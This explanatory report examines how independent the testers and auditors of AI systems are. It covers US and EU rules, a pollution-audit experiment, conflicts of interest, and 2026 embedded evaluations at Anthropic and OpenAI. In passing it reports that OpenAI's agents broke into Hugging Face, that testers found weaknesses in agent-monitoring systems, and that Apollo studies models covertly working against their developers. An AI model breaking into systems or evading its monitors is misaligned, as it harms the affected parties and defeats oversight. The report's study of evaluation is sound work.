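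NIST's standard is much easier to meet. Measure 1.3 of its *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors, in-house experts "who did not serve as front-line developers for the system", or both. The bank could therefore satisfy it with the colleague from the fraud department. The same measure also calls for organisations to consult users, affected communities and people outside the development team, but only as far as their own risk tolerance requires.

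### What American lawmakers have added

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, each company must annually "retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor lists the staff involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins'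 *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Unlike a red team, which attacks the model, a compliance auditor checks whether the company has published a safety framework, follows it and reports what the Act requires. The framework must describe how the company approaches the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the company's report on each new model must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. These provisions don't require the company to let an outsider attack the model, so it seems a company with only an in-house red team could pass the audit, as long as it is open about the arrangement.

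California instead regulated the auditors first. Under SB 813, which became law on September 9, 2026, a state agency must decide by 2028 what an AI auditor needs to call itself an "independent verification organization". The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has the most useful definition of independence in any of these laws. The agency must consider whether an auditor has "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed" and reaches its conclusions free from that party's control. It must also have a procedure for suspending or removing auditors, and must consider conflicts of interest as one of the grounds for doing so.

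SB 813 expressly lets developers go without an auditor, but it gives them one reason to hire one. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court may treat an audit under a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. AB 1405, which became law the same day according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register. Anyone who offers or conducts AI audits, as the law defines them, will have to join it and meet related requirements, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

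Other states are still experimenting. Kalkar and colleagues list a Connecticut pilot with up to five verification organisations and a Virginia study of whether such bodies would be useful. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would have the Department of Commerce license assessors to check every six months that large developers were controlling catastrophic risks. The company would at least no longer decide who is qualified. A discussion draft from June 2026 would give most of the licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

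The White House accord came last. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and no court can enforce it. As in Illinois, an external auditor might review a company's controls without ever attacking a model.

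### Two precedents from banking

Financial regulators have had longer to think about when a company may test itself. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, larger financial firms must undergo threat-led penetration tests, normally at least every three years. A red team attacks the firm's live systems, imitating the criminals or states most likely to target it. TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's guide to running these tests, predates DORA, and the bank revised it in 2025 to match.

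DORA lets a firm use its own staff as the red team if the supervising authority approves and checks that the firm has enough dedicated people and avoids conflicts of interest. An outside company must supply the threat intelligence, meaning research into who would attack the firm and how. The firm must also use outside testers for every third test. The largest banks, those that the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use them every time.

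The rule on threat intelligence addresses blind spots by having someone from outside research what a real attacker would try, even when a firm's own staff carry out the attack. An AI developer could copy this cheaply by having an outsider write the attack plan for its in-house team. The rule that every third test must use outside testers is weaker than it sounds, because a firm on a three-year cycle could go nine years between outside attacks, and language models change far too quickly for a gap that long.

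DORA's detailed standards also set out the experience outside testers should have. The leader of the red team normally needs at least five years in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two other members need two years each. The EU's AI Code asks for less experience in attacking systems. It treats a relevant doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years' work in a related field as signs that a member of an evaluation team is qualified. A virologist could meet that standard without ever having attacked a system. The standard is reasonable for testing what a model knows about viruses, but it is a poor guide to whether she could get past a filter.

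In 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on statistical models, which can misjudge loans or market risks. They asked for validation by people who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. These people could work for the same bank, and builders could do some of the checking themselves if an independent person reviewed it critically. The regulators called the aim "effective challenge" and said it depended on incentives, competence and influence. Influence meant having enough standing in the bank to get a bad model changed, and the airport testers in the 1990s had no comparable standing.

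Both precedents accept inside testers, but a government examiner can read the bank validators' file and penalise the bank if the validators weren't really independent. Most AI developers' in-house red teams are not subject to such an examiner, so the precedents are weaker support for in-house AI testing than they seem.

### Distance and assurance are different things

A tester can be fully independent of the developer and still have to take its word for almost everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including systems that only its staff use.

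| Level | What it means | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The peak of current practice | A starting point for all developers of frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader view of its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions on trust | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |
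| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |

The scale shows why the bank's choice of tester does not settle how far customers can trust the result. Suppose a government institute attacks the agent through the bank's public website. The institute has no ties to the safety team, but it cannot tell whether the version on the website is the one customers will use next month. The fraud department's analyst can quickly check that. Readers of either report still have to trust the bank, because the analyst works for it and the institute relies on it to provide the right version.

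Nobody can yet deliver the top two levels, so a developer that claims outsiders have ruled out any deception is claiming too much. The proposal's lead author works for AVERI, an organisation devoted to AI auditing, and several co-authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the proposal. They concede that AAL-1, their starting point for everyone, is already the best of current practice, so they are asking most developers to catch up with the leaders rather than do something new.

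### How much distance is enough

Outsiders cost money, and they start out knowing less about the system. The bank should still use them where a missed flaw would do serious harm, or where people who cannot check the result themselves will rely on it.

The value of an outside team depends on how much each missed flaw costs. In the earlier made-up example, a second inside team left 28 of 100 flaws undiscovered, and a weaker outside team left 20. If each remaining flaw costs the bank $1,000, the outside team saves it $8,000 more than the inside one, which would barely cover a week of a security firm's time. At $1 million per flaw, the outside team saves $8 million more, far more than its fee.

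The choice of red team also depends on who will rely on the result. If only the safety team uses it, explaining findings away misleads mainly the team itself, which will have to deal with the consequences. Customers and regulators see only the report and cannot tell which findings the testers explained away, so they need testers with less reason to do so.

The table combines the two. It gives the minimum distance from the builders, who should go on testing in every case.

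| If a clean result turns out to be wrong | Only the builders rely on it | The rest of the organisation relies on it | Customers, regulators or the public rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor harm, easy to undo | The builders | A colleague who did not build the system | A colleague who did not build the system |
| Serious harm, but recoverable | A colleague who did not build the system | A separate team with its own reporting line | Outsiders for major releases, a separate inside team in between |
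| Severe or irreversible harm | A separate team with its own reporting line | Outsiders who choose their own methods | Several outside teams, at least one of which the developer neither chose nor pays |

No regulator has adopted this table, though parts of it follow existing practice. The idea of using a colleague who did not build the system comes from NIST. The alternation between inside and outside teams comes from DORA, but the cycle here is shorter. For the bottom row, NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) suggests that outside evaluation may be necessary for the riskiest systems. The bottom right-hand cell goes beyond any rule now in force, and the FRONTIER AI Act would come closest to it.

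The shortage of good testers is a reason not to have outsiders test everything, even though any result could be wrong. A skilled team that spends a week testing a program for booking meeting rooms has one less week to test a model that might help someone make a weapon. Kalkar and colleagues accept that a developer's own tests are sometimes enough, and they decide this by use rather than by model. If a model both drafts emails and screens job applicants, for example, only the screening may need an independent check. Besides severity and reversibility, they would consider how sensitive the data is, how much the system does on its own, how many people it affects, how vulnerable those people are, and whether they can contest a decision.

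The bank's agent belongs in the middle row of the table, on the right. A leaked balance can help a fraudster or expose a family quarrel, but the bank can usually compensate the customer. Customers cannot test the filter themselves. So a security firm should attack the agent before launch and after any major change to the model, while the fraud department tests smaller updates. If the bank later lets the agent approve transfers of any size, it should check the table again.

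The builders should not pick the row. At the bank, the safety team would probably call a leaked balance a minor harm, because it has seen worse and wants to launch on time. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set the criteria, rather than the builders or the testers, who might decide that everything needs testing. Where no law applies, the bank could ask its head of complaints to choose, since that person knows what happened to customers the last time an account leaked.

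## Money, careers and other conflicts of interest

Suppose the bank picks a security firm to attack its agent and pays it $200,000. Next year the safety team, whose filter the firm has just tested, will decide whether to hire it again. Say the team renews the contract with probability 0.8 after a favourable report and 0.5 after an unfavourable one. An unfavourable report then costs the firm, on average,

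$200,000 × (0.8 − 0.5) = $60,000

in revenue from next year's contract. Nobody has to threaten the firm or offer it a bonus. This year's fee is the same whatever the firm reports, and the pressure comes entirely from the hope of another one.

The loss in profit is smaller, because the firm saves the cost of doing the work and may find another client. But a firm that hopes to keep the bank for many years has more to lose. If the same odds apply every year and all the firm's later reports are favourable, the bank's future contracts are worth $800,000 on average after a favourable report this year and $500,000 after an unfavourable one, so a single unfavourable report costs the firm $300,000 on average.

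The fear of getting caught discourages false reports, though it may not do so strongly. If somebody rechecked one report in five and always recognised a false one, a firm that could gain $60,000 from a false report would expect to lose money by it only if the penalty were more than $300,000 (60,000 ÷ 0.2).

Lenient reports can also become common even if no reviewer changes a judgement to please a client. Suppose a strict firm criticises half of the systems it tests and a lenient firm criticises a tenth, each according to its honest judgement. If clients renew 80 per cent of the time after an uncritical report and 50 per cent of the time after a critical one, the strict firm keeps a client for another year 65 per cent of the time and the lenient firm 77 per cent. After five renewal decisions, the strict firm still has 12 per cent of its original clients and the lenient firm 27 per cent. Clients'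 renewal decisions therefore favour lenient firms, even though money has not influenced either firm's judgements.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on conflicts of interest comes from outside AI. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reported a two-year randomised experiment in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator.

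Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and the researchers estimated that an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. So many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

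The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned 233 of them at random to a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
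3. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

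Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. At these plants, 29 per cent of the audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to raise suspicion than very low readings. The researchers chose some of these plants because their auditors also worked under the new system, so 29 per cent is only a rough estimate for the whole state.

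Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass, a drop of 23 percentage points. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Each year roughly a third of plants filed no audit, but the rates in the two groups did not differ significantly.

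Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. These firms were more truthful at plants where the new system applied than at plants that chose and paid them, so differences in honesty or skill between firms cannot explain the improvement.

### Which change did the work

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes improved reporting, because every plant in the new system got all four. Testing each combination would have taken 16 groups of about 30 plants each. Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that it improved reporting further, but that comparison was not randomised.

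They argued that the changes depended on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would keep getting work, and back-checks alone would be a weak deterrent. Higher pay without back-checks would leave room for bribes. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements. An AI developer that copied only the central payment could not expect an improvement close to 80 per cent.

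### How far the result transfers to AI

AI companies commonly choose and pay the testers of their own systems and receive the testers' reports, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cautioned that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and there are at least three reasons to expect AI testing to differ.

One difference between measuring chimney emissions and red-teaming an AI system is that a second laboratory can measure the same chimney a few days later and expect a similar number. Two honest red teams may disagree because one was more skilled or luckier, and there is no measurement to check a report against when it found no problems.

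Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman that could serve as a partial substitute. The person who commissions an inspection secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. At the bank, the head of complaints could ask an engineer outside the safety team to plant a weakness in the test copy of the filter. If the firm missed it, the bank would have a reason to doubt the rest of a clean report, although a planted weakness may be easier or harder to find than a real one.

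AI testers are also harder to swap than auditors. More auditors wanted to join the Gujarat scheme than it could use, whereas only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, according to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A random draw would have to be limited to qualified teams, because a team of biologists sent to test a bank's filter would be independent but of almost no use. For some subjects, there may be only two or three qualified teams.

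The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity. Few AI developers face such penalties after a bad report. The experiment is therefore good evidence that payment by the tested company distorts reports, but much weaker evidence that honest reports would make AI systems safer.

### Remedies and what they cost

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy, but it does not remove the $60,000 incentive. Readers learn that they should discount a clean report, but not by how much. Suppose half of all systems have a serious flaw and the firm finds it 80 per cent of the time. If the firm reports every flaw it finds, a system with a clean report has about a 17 per cent chance of being flawed. If it keeps quiet about half of them, the chance is about 38 per cent. A reader who knows only that the bank paid for the test cannot tell which figure is closer to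 the truth. Disclosure does make criticism more believable, because a firm that criticises a paying client is acting against its own interest.

A ban on pay that depends on the result costs almost nothing and prevents crude bonuses. The Illinois audit law already contains such a ban. But the firm in the example already has a fixed fee, so the ban would not reduce its expected loss. A three-year contract that the bank could not cancel over the findings would do more, since the firm would be sure of next year's work whatever it reported. However, the bank would be stuck with the firm if it had chosen badly, and the pressure would return in the final year.

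An evaluator can also refuse payment, but then someone else has to fund the work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, considered philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the field. An unpaid evaluator still needs the developer's permission.

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a pooled fund instead. Each large developer would contribute perhaps 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators. If it ignored the developers' preferences, an adverse report would cost an evaluator nothing. If lobbying by developers meant that an adverse report cut the evaluator's chance of renewal by 0.05, the expected loss would be $10,000 instead of $60,000.

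The weakness of a pooled fund is that all the contributors would like mild reports. Koivula and Tlaie wanted an independent non-profit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, but companies that contribute voluntarily can stop contributing. A compulsory levy would prevent that, though it would need a law.

They also recommended rotation, which means replacing an evaluator after a set period. A firm in its last permitted year has no renewal to protect. But Gujarat's existing three-year limit did not prevent the false reports, perhaps because an auditor known for leniency could easily find another client. Rotation also loses knowledge, because each new team has to learn how the filter works.

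A cooling-off period stops a tester from joining the developer for some time after an engagement, so she has less reason to use the test to win a job there. But she also gives up some of the best-paid work in her field, and some good people will refuse the engagement. Developers may want such clauses to protect their intellectual property, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists contractual cooling-off periods among the ways to do this. A clause written for that purpose might keep a tester from joining the developer's rivals but leave her free to join the developer itself, which would not make her more independent.

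### The evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. One of its requirements is to minimise conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks and helped to write the standard, explained how it meets that requirement in its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*:

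- It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others. Its public reports disclose which.
- It never accepts funding that depends on the results.
- It does not let AI developers exercise organisational or financial control over its research or assessments.
- It discloses other potential conflicts that bear on the assessment.

These are SecureBio's own ways of meeting the standard, and other members may meet it differently. SecureBio's approach allows an evaluator to take a developer's money. In the renewal example, an evaluator whose fee only covers its costs would lose little profit if the developer didn't renew, but a small organisation could still be left paying staff who have no work.

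On September 18, 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter with stricter demands. They wanted embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. At a minimum, they said, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant commercial business with them, or reward them based on their findings. Only the condition about other business clearly goes beyond SecureBio's list.

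### Accenture at Anthropic

That same day Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI subsidiary, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly.

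Anthropic and Accenture were already in business together. Anthropic (2025) had announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group nine months earlier, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models. So Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt the models it will now test.

This tie could easily matter more than the evaluation fee. Suppose, for illustration, that Accenture makes $100 million a year from helping clients use Claude. If an alarming report drove away 1 per cent of that business, Accenture would lose $1 million, many times the loss in the bank's example. Koivula and Tlaie cited a similar arrangement at Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. American law now restricts the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

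Accenture has some protection against pressure from Anthropic because it has many other clients. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) noted that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. A customer who gave up on Claude might still hire Accenture to install a competitor's model. But Accenture would then have a reason to go easy on OpenAI too, which matters because it plans to evaluate other developers.

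SecureBio's rules would allow Accenture to take the job as long as its fee did not depend on the results, Anthropic did not control its work, and its public reports disclosed the joint business group. The open letter's conditions would rule Accenture out if the group counts as significant commercial business, which seems very likely given its scale.

Anthropic has mostly responded to the objection about who pays. It said it was funding Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It also stressed that the deal is not exclusive and that it will announce other evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. But Anthropic did not reply when NPR asked about the joint business group, and Accenture referred NPR to press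 releases that do not mention the possible conflict.

Urgency is a fair reason to start before a pooled fund exists, but it does not explain the choice of a business partner. The fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed would also be small compared with this deal. Anthropic's $1 billion comes to about $200 million a year, which the fund would match only if four companies contributed at the top rate.

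### METR at OpenAI

METR, by contrast, says it takes no payment from AI companies or their executives, which meets the open letter's condition on pay. It therefore had no fee to lose when it spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 with Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

METR has disclosed that it uses AI companies' products without paying for all the computing power, and that this, along with its work with unreleased models, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". An evaluator should not have to pay for the access that a test requires, just as an accountant does not pay to see a client's books. Free use for the evaluator's other research is closer to a payment, so reports that separate the two help readers.

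METR also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and employees. Those critics draw much of their material from METR's own disclosures, and a less scrupulous evaluator would avoid such criticism by disclosing less. By the measures in the open letter, METR is still clearly more independent of OpenAI than Accenture is of Anthropic, but the letter's minimum conditions do not cover evaluators' friendships with company staff or their wish to be invited back.

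### Former colleagues, friends and the next invitation

*How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues against these looser ties. It notes that METR's chief executive used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that the chief technology officer of Britain's AISI led OpenAI's governance team. It argues that evaluators who share a culture with developers will look for the same failures, that those with friends at a developer will want to seem reasonable to them, and that those who may work there one day will avoid offending it. The essay's author also has an interest, since it ends by suggesting that donors support ControlAI instead.

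One reader replied that financial regulators also recruit from Wall Street, because few other people understand finance, and that critics should attack particular decisions rather than associations. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked on nuclear power and on AI evaluation for the British government, made a similar point to NPR, saying that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the developers.

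A CV does not reliably show which of these ties matter. A tester who left a developer five years ago and sold her shares has useful knowledge and little to gain. Another who left last spring may still hold shares he cannot sell yet, which Koivula and Tlaie consider particularly likely among people recruited from AI companies. He should not judge that company's models until he has sold his shares. A tester's plans also matter, and they are harder to check than past jobs.

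An organisation can also hope to gain from the company it assesses. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of models, as one of its first four embedded assessors. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a start-up's owners may later want to sell, and a harsh report could put off a likely buyer. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a section on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. These measures suit an individual looking for a job better than a company that might be for sale.

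Unlike financial and career interests, shared beliefs don't bias testers in a predictable direction. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone could exaggerate a finding, or could go easy on a developer she regards as the least reckless. Shared beliefs can also bring shared blind spots. The other three assessors that OpenAI chose were METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and two of Apollo's co-founders had left for Goodfire. Cooling-off periods and pooled funds don't address blind spots, but a tester from another trade might help, such as a retired fraud investigator in the bank's case.

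The wish for future access is the conflict of interest that most resembles a financial one. If another invitation is worth $200,000 to an unpaid evaluator, and an adverse report cuts the chance of getting one from 0.8 to 0.5, the evaluator faces the same expected loss of $60,000 as the bank's security firm. The ControlAI adviser says that insiders at evaluation organisations privately described a fear of losing access, though the essay does not name them. A promise of several years' access, whatever the findings, would reduce this fear, as a long contract protects a fee.

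METR's experience at OpenAI is mixed evidence. OpenAI chose METR as an embedded assessor after the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, so examining an embarrassing incident did not stop it from being invited back. But in October OpenAI had dismissed three employees who, according to Mowshowitz, were closely involved with that investigation. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed the employees' account and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, an evaluator can keep its access and still learn less if the staff it needs to question are afraid to talk.

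A team can still use people with ties to the bank, such as a former member of its safety team. Someone with no shares in the bank, no plans to work there and no close friends on the safety team should decide whether her findings count as failures.

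## Agreeing access and control of the report

Suppose the bank invites a non-profit to attack its agent. A foundation covers the cost, and nobody on the team owns shares in the bank, hopes to work there or has friends on the safety team. The bank's lawyers then send a contract that lets the team send messages to the agent but not read the filter's code. The team may question three engineers chosen by the head of the safety team. The bank may delete anything it calls confidential from the report and decide whether to publish the rest.

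A red team with no conflict of interest has no reason to soften its findings, but its contract can still limit what it finds out and what it is free to say. The team may never discover, for example, that a filter reads one message at a time, and if it does, customers may never hear about it. The team should negotiate these terms before the work starts, when it can still turn the job down.

| Clause | Wording that protects the team | Wording that binds it |
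|---|---|---|
| What it may see | Whatever an employee doing similar work could see, with reasons for any refusal | The items listed in the annex |
| Whom it may question | Any employee willing to talk | Employees whom the bank nominates |
| Who approves its members | The bank may object to a person in writing, on security grounds | The bank must approve each member |
| How long it stays | Until it finishes the agreed tests, up to six months | Two weeks, which the bank may extend |
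| Who may redact | The bank may remove certain kinds of sensitive detail, and the team says whether this affects its conclusions | The bank may remove confidential information |
| Who publishes | The team, 60 days after the bank receives the report | The bank, when it sees fit |

The wording is made up for the bank, but much of the middle column follows the recommendations of Charnock and colleagues on contracts for embedded assessments.

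### Embedded assessments in 2026

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work at the developer with access to its internal systems, staff and records. Before 2026, most outside evaluators sent messages to a model over the internet and studied the replies. METR ran the first embedded assessment in March 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and found previously unknown weaknesses.

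That summer METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in on site at OpenAI. They also tested OpenAI's monitoring between July 21 and August 11, in what seems to have been a separate exercise with one researcher from each organisation. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the testers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

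On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised an outside team "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and promised evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic soon named Accenture, its business partner, as its first embedded evaluator. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16.

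The table compares the four, drawing on the OpenAI and Apollo announcements that Mowshowitz quoted at length and on a few details from press reports. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides | Time, people and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Six people for four months; two public reports |
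| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to find and correct unwanted behaviour during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run that existing tests may have missed | Samples of checkpoints, of the model's recorded attempts at tasks, and of monitoring records | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
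| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |

Goodfire's job is closest to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, which means providing skills the developer lacks. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work. METR can choose its own lines of inquiry, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey.

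Mowshowitz also pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Amodei had given that kind of check as a main reason for having embedded evaluators. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also included a version of it in the principles for outside assessors that it published in September. One question in those principles was whether staff had met the conditions of a safety case, the company's structured argument that it is managing a risk adequately.

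### What the team may see

Contracts usually limit access to an attached list of items, which the team has to agree to before it knows what exists. If the bank's filter skips certain kinds of message, an outsider won't know to ask for the list of exceptions. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators see whatever the developer's staff would see when doing similar work. The developer should also grant later requests unless it can give the evaluators a specific reason not to.

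They also want evaluators to combine evidence from the systems, the staff and the documents, because each is a check on the others. The bank's written policy requires somebody to read every alert within a day. The logs show whether anybody did, and an engineer can explain that nobody works on Sundays. A team that saw only the policy would wrongly report that every alert is read within a day.

Developers have good reason to be careful, since an evaluator who learns how a company trains its models could take that knowledge to a competitor. But a developer can give evaluators broad access on site while strictly controlling what they take away. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its inspectors get a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. METR and Redwood's researchers accepted similar limits when they tested OpenAI's monitoring. They were escorted on site and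 used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. In return, they got what they called "a deep level of access" to the company's infrastructure.

Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may have trouble telling when OpenAI breaks that promise, because almost everything about how a company trains a model is intellectual property. Apollo can at least list in its reports the questions it couldn't assess, so readers can see the gaps.

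### The promise of employee-like access

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the November programme as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the Slack messages in which staff discuss their work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it has an interest in the dispute too.

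OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. That is far more than outside testers usually got a year earlier. Mowshowitz thought the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge but called them good if they turn out to be a first step.

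"Employee-like" is a vague standard, because few employees of a large company can see everything. METR made it more precise in October by proposing access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". An OpenAI researcher studying misbehaving models could presumably message any colleague and follow a lead from one training run into another. The assessors can't, so the November terms don't meet the pledge by METR's measure. OpenAI replied that it will go further later, which is a reason for patience but not evidence that the first phase is employee-like.

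OpenAI also said the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz found this plausible but worried that OpenAI had mentioned the accord and left out Altman's pledge.

### Whom the team may question

Suppose 40 people at the bank have worked on the agent, and four of them know that the filter ignores earlier messages. If the team picks six of the 40 at random, it has about a 49 per cent chance of questioning at least one of the four. If it picks ten, the chance is about 70 per cent. If the head of the safety team picks them instead, the selection could leave out all four.

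OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. According to NPR, if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The rule has some justification, because informal talk can reveal personal information or trade secrets unrelated to the assessment. But an employee who worries about her manager's project is unlikely to tell the assessors if the company will hear about the conversation first.

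Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also lets Apollo use information from a conversation with an employee in a report only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose the bank's contract has the same rule, and an engineer tells the team that the filter switches off when traffic is heavy. The team asks the bank to attest to this. If the bank agrees, the team can publish the statement as the bank's. If the bank declines, the team can test the claim by sending the agent thousands of messages at once, and publish the result as its own finding. If the contract forbids that test, the team can report only that the bank declined to attest to something an employee said about the filter.

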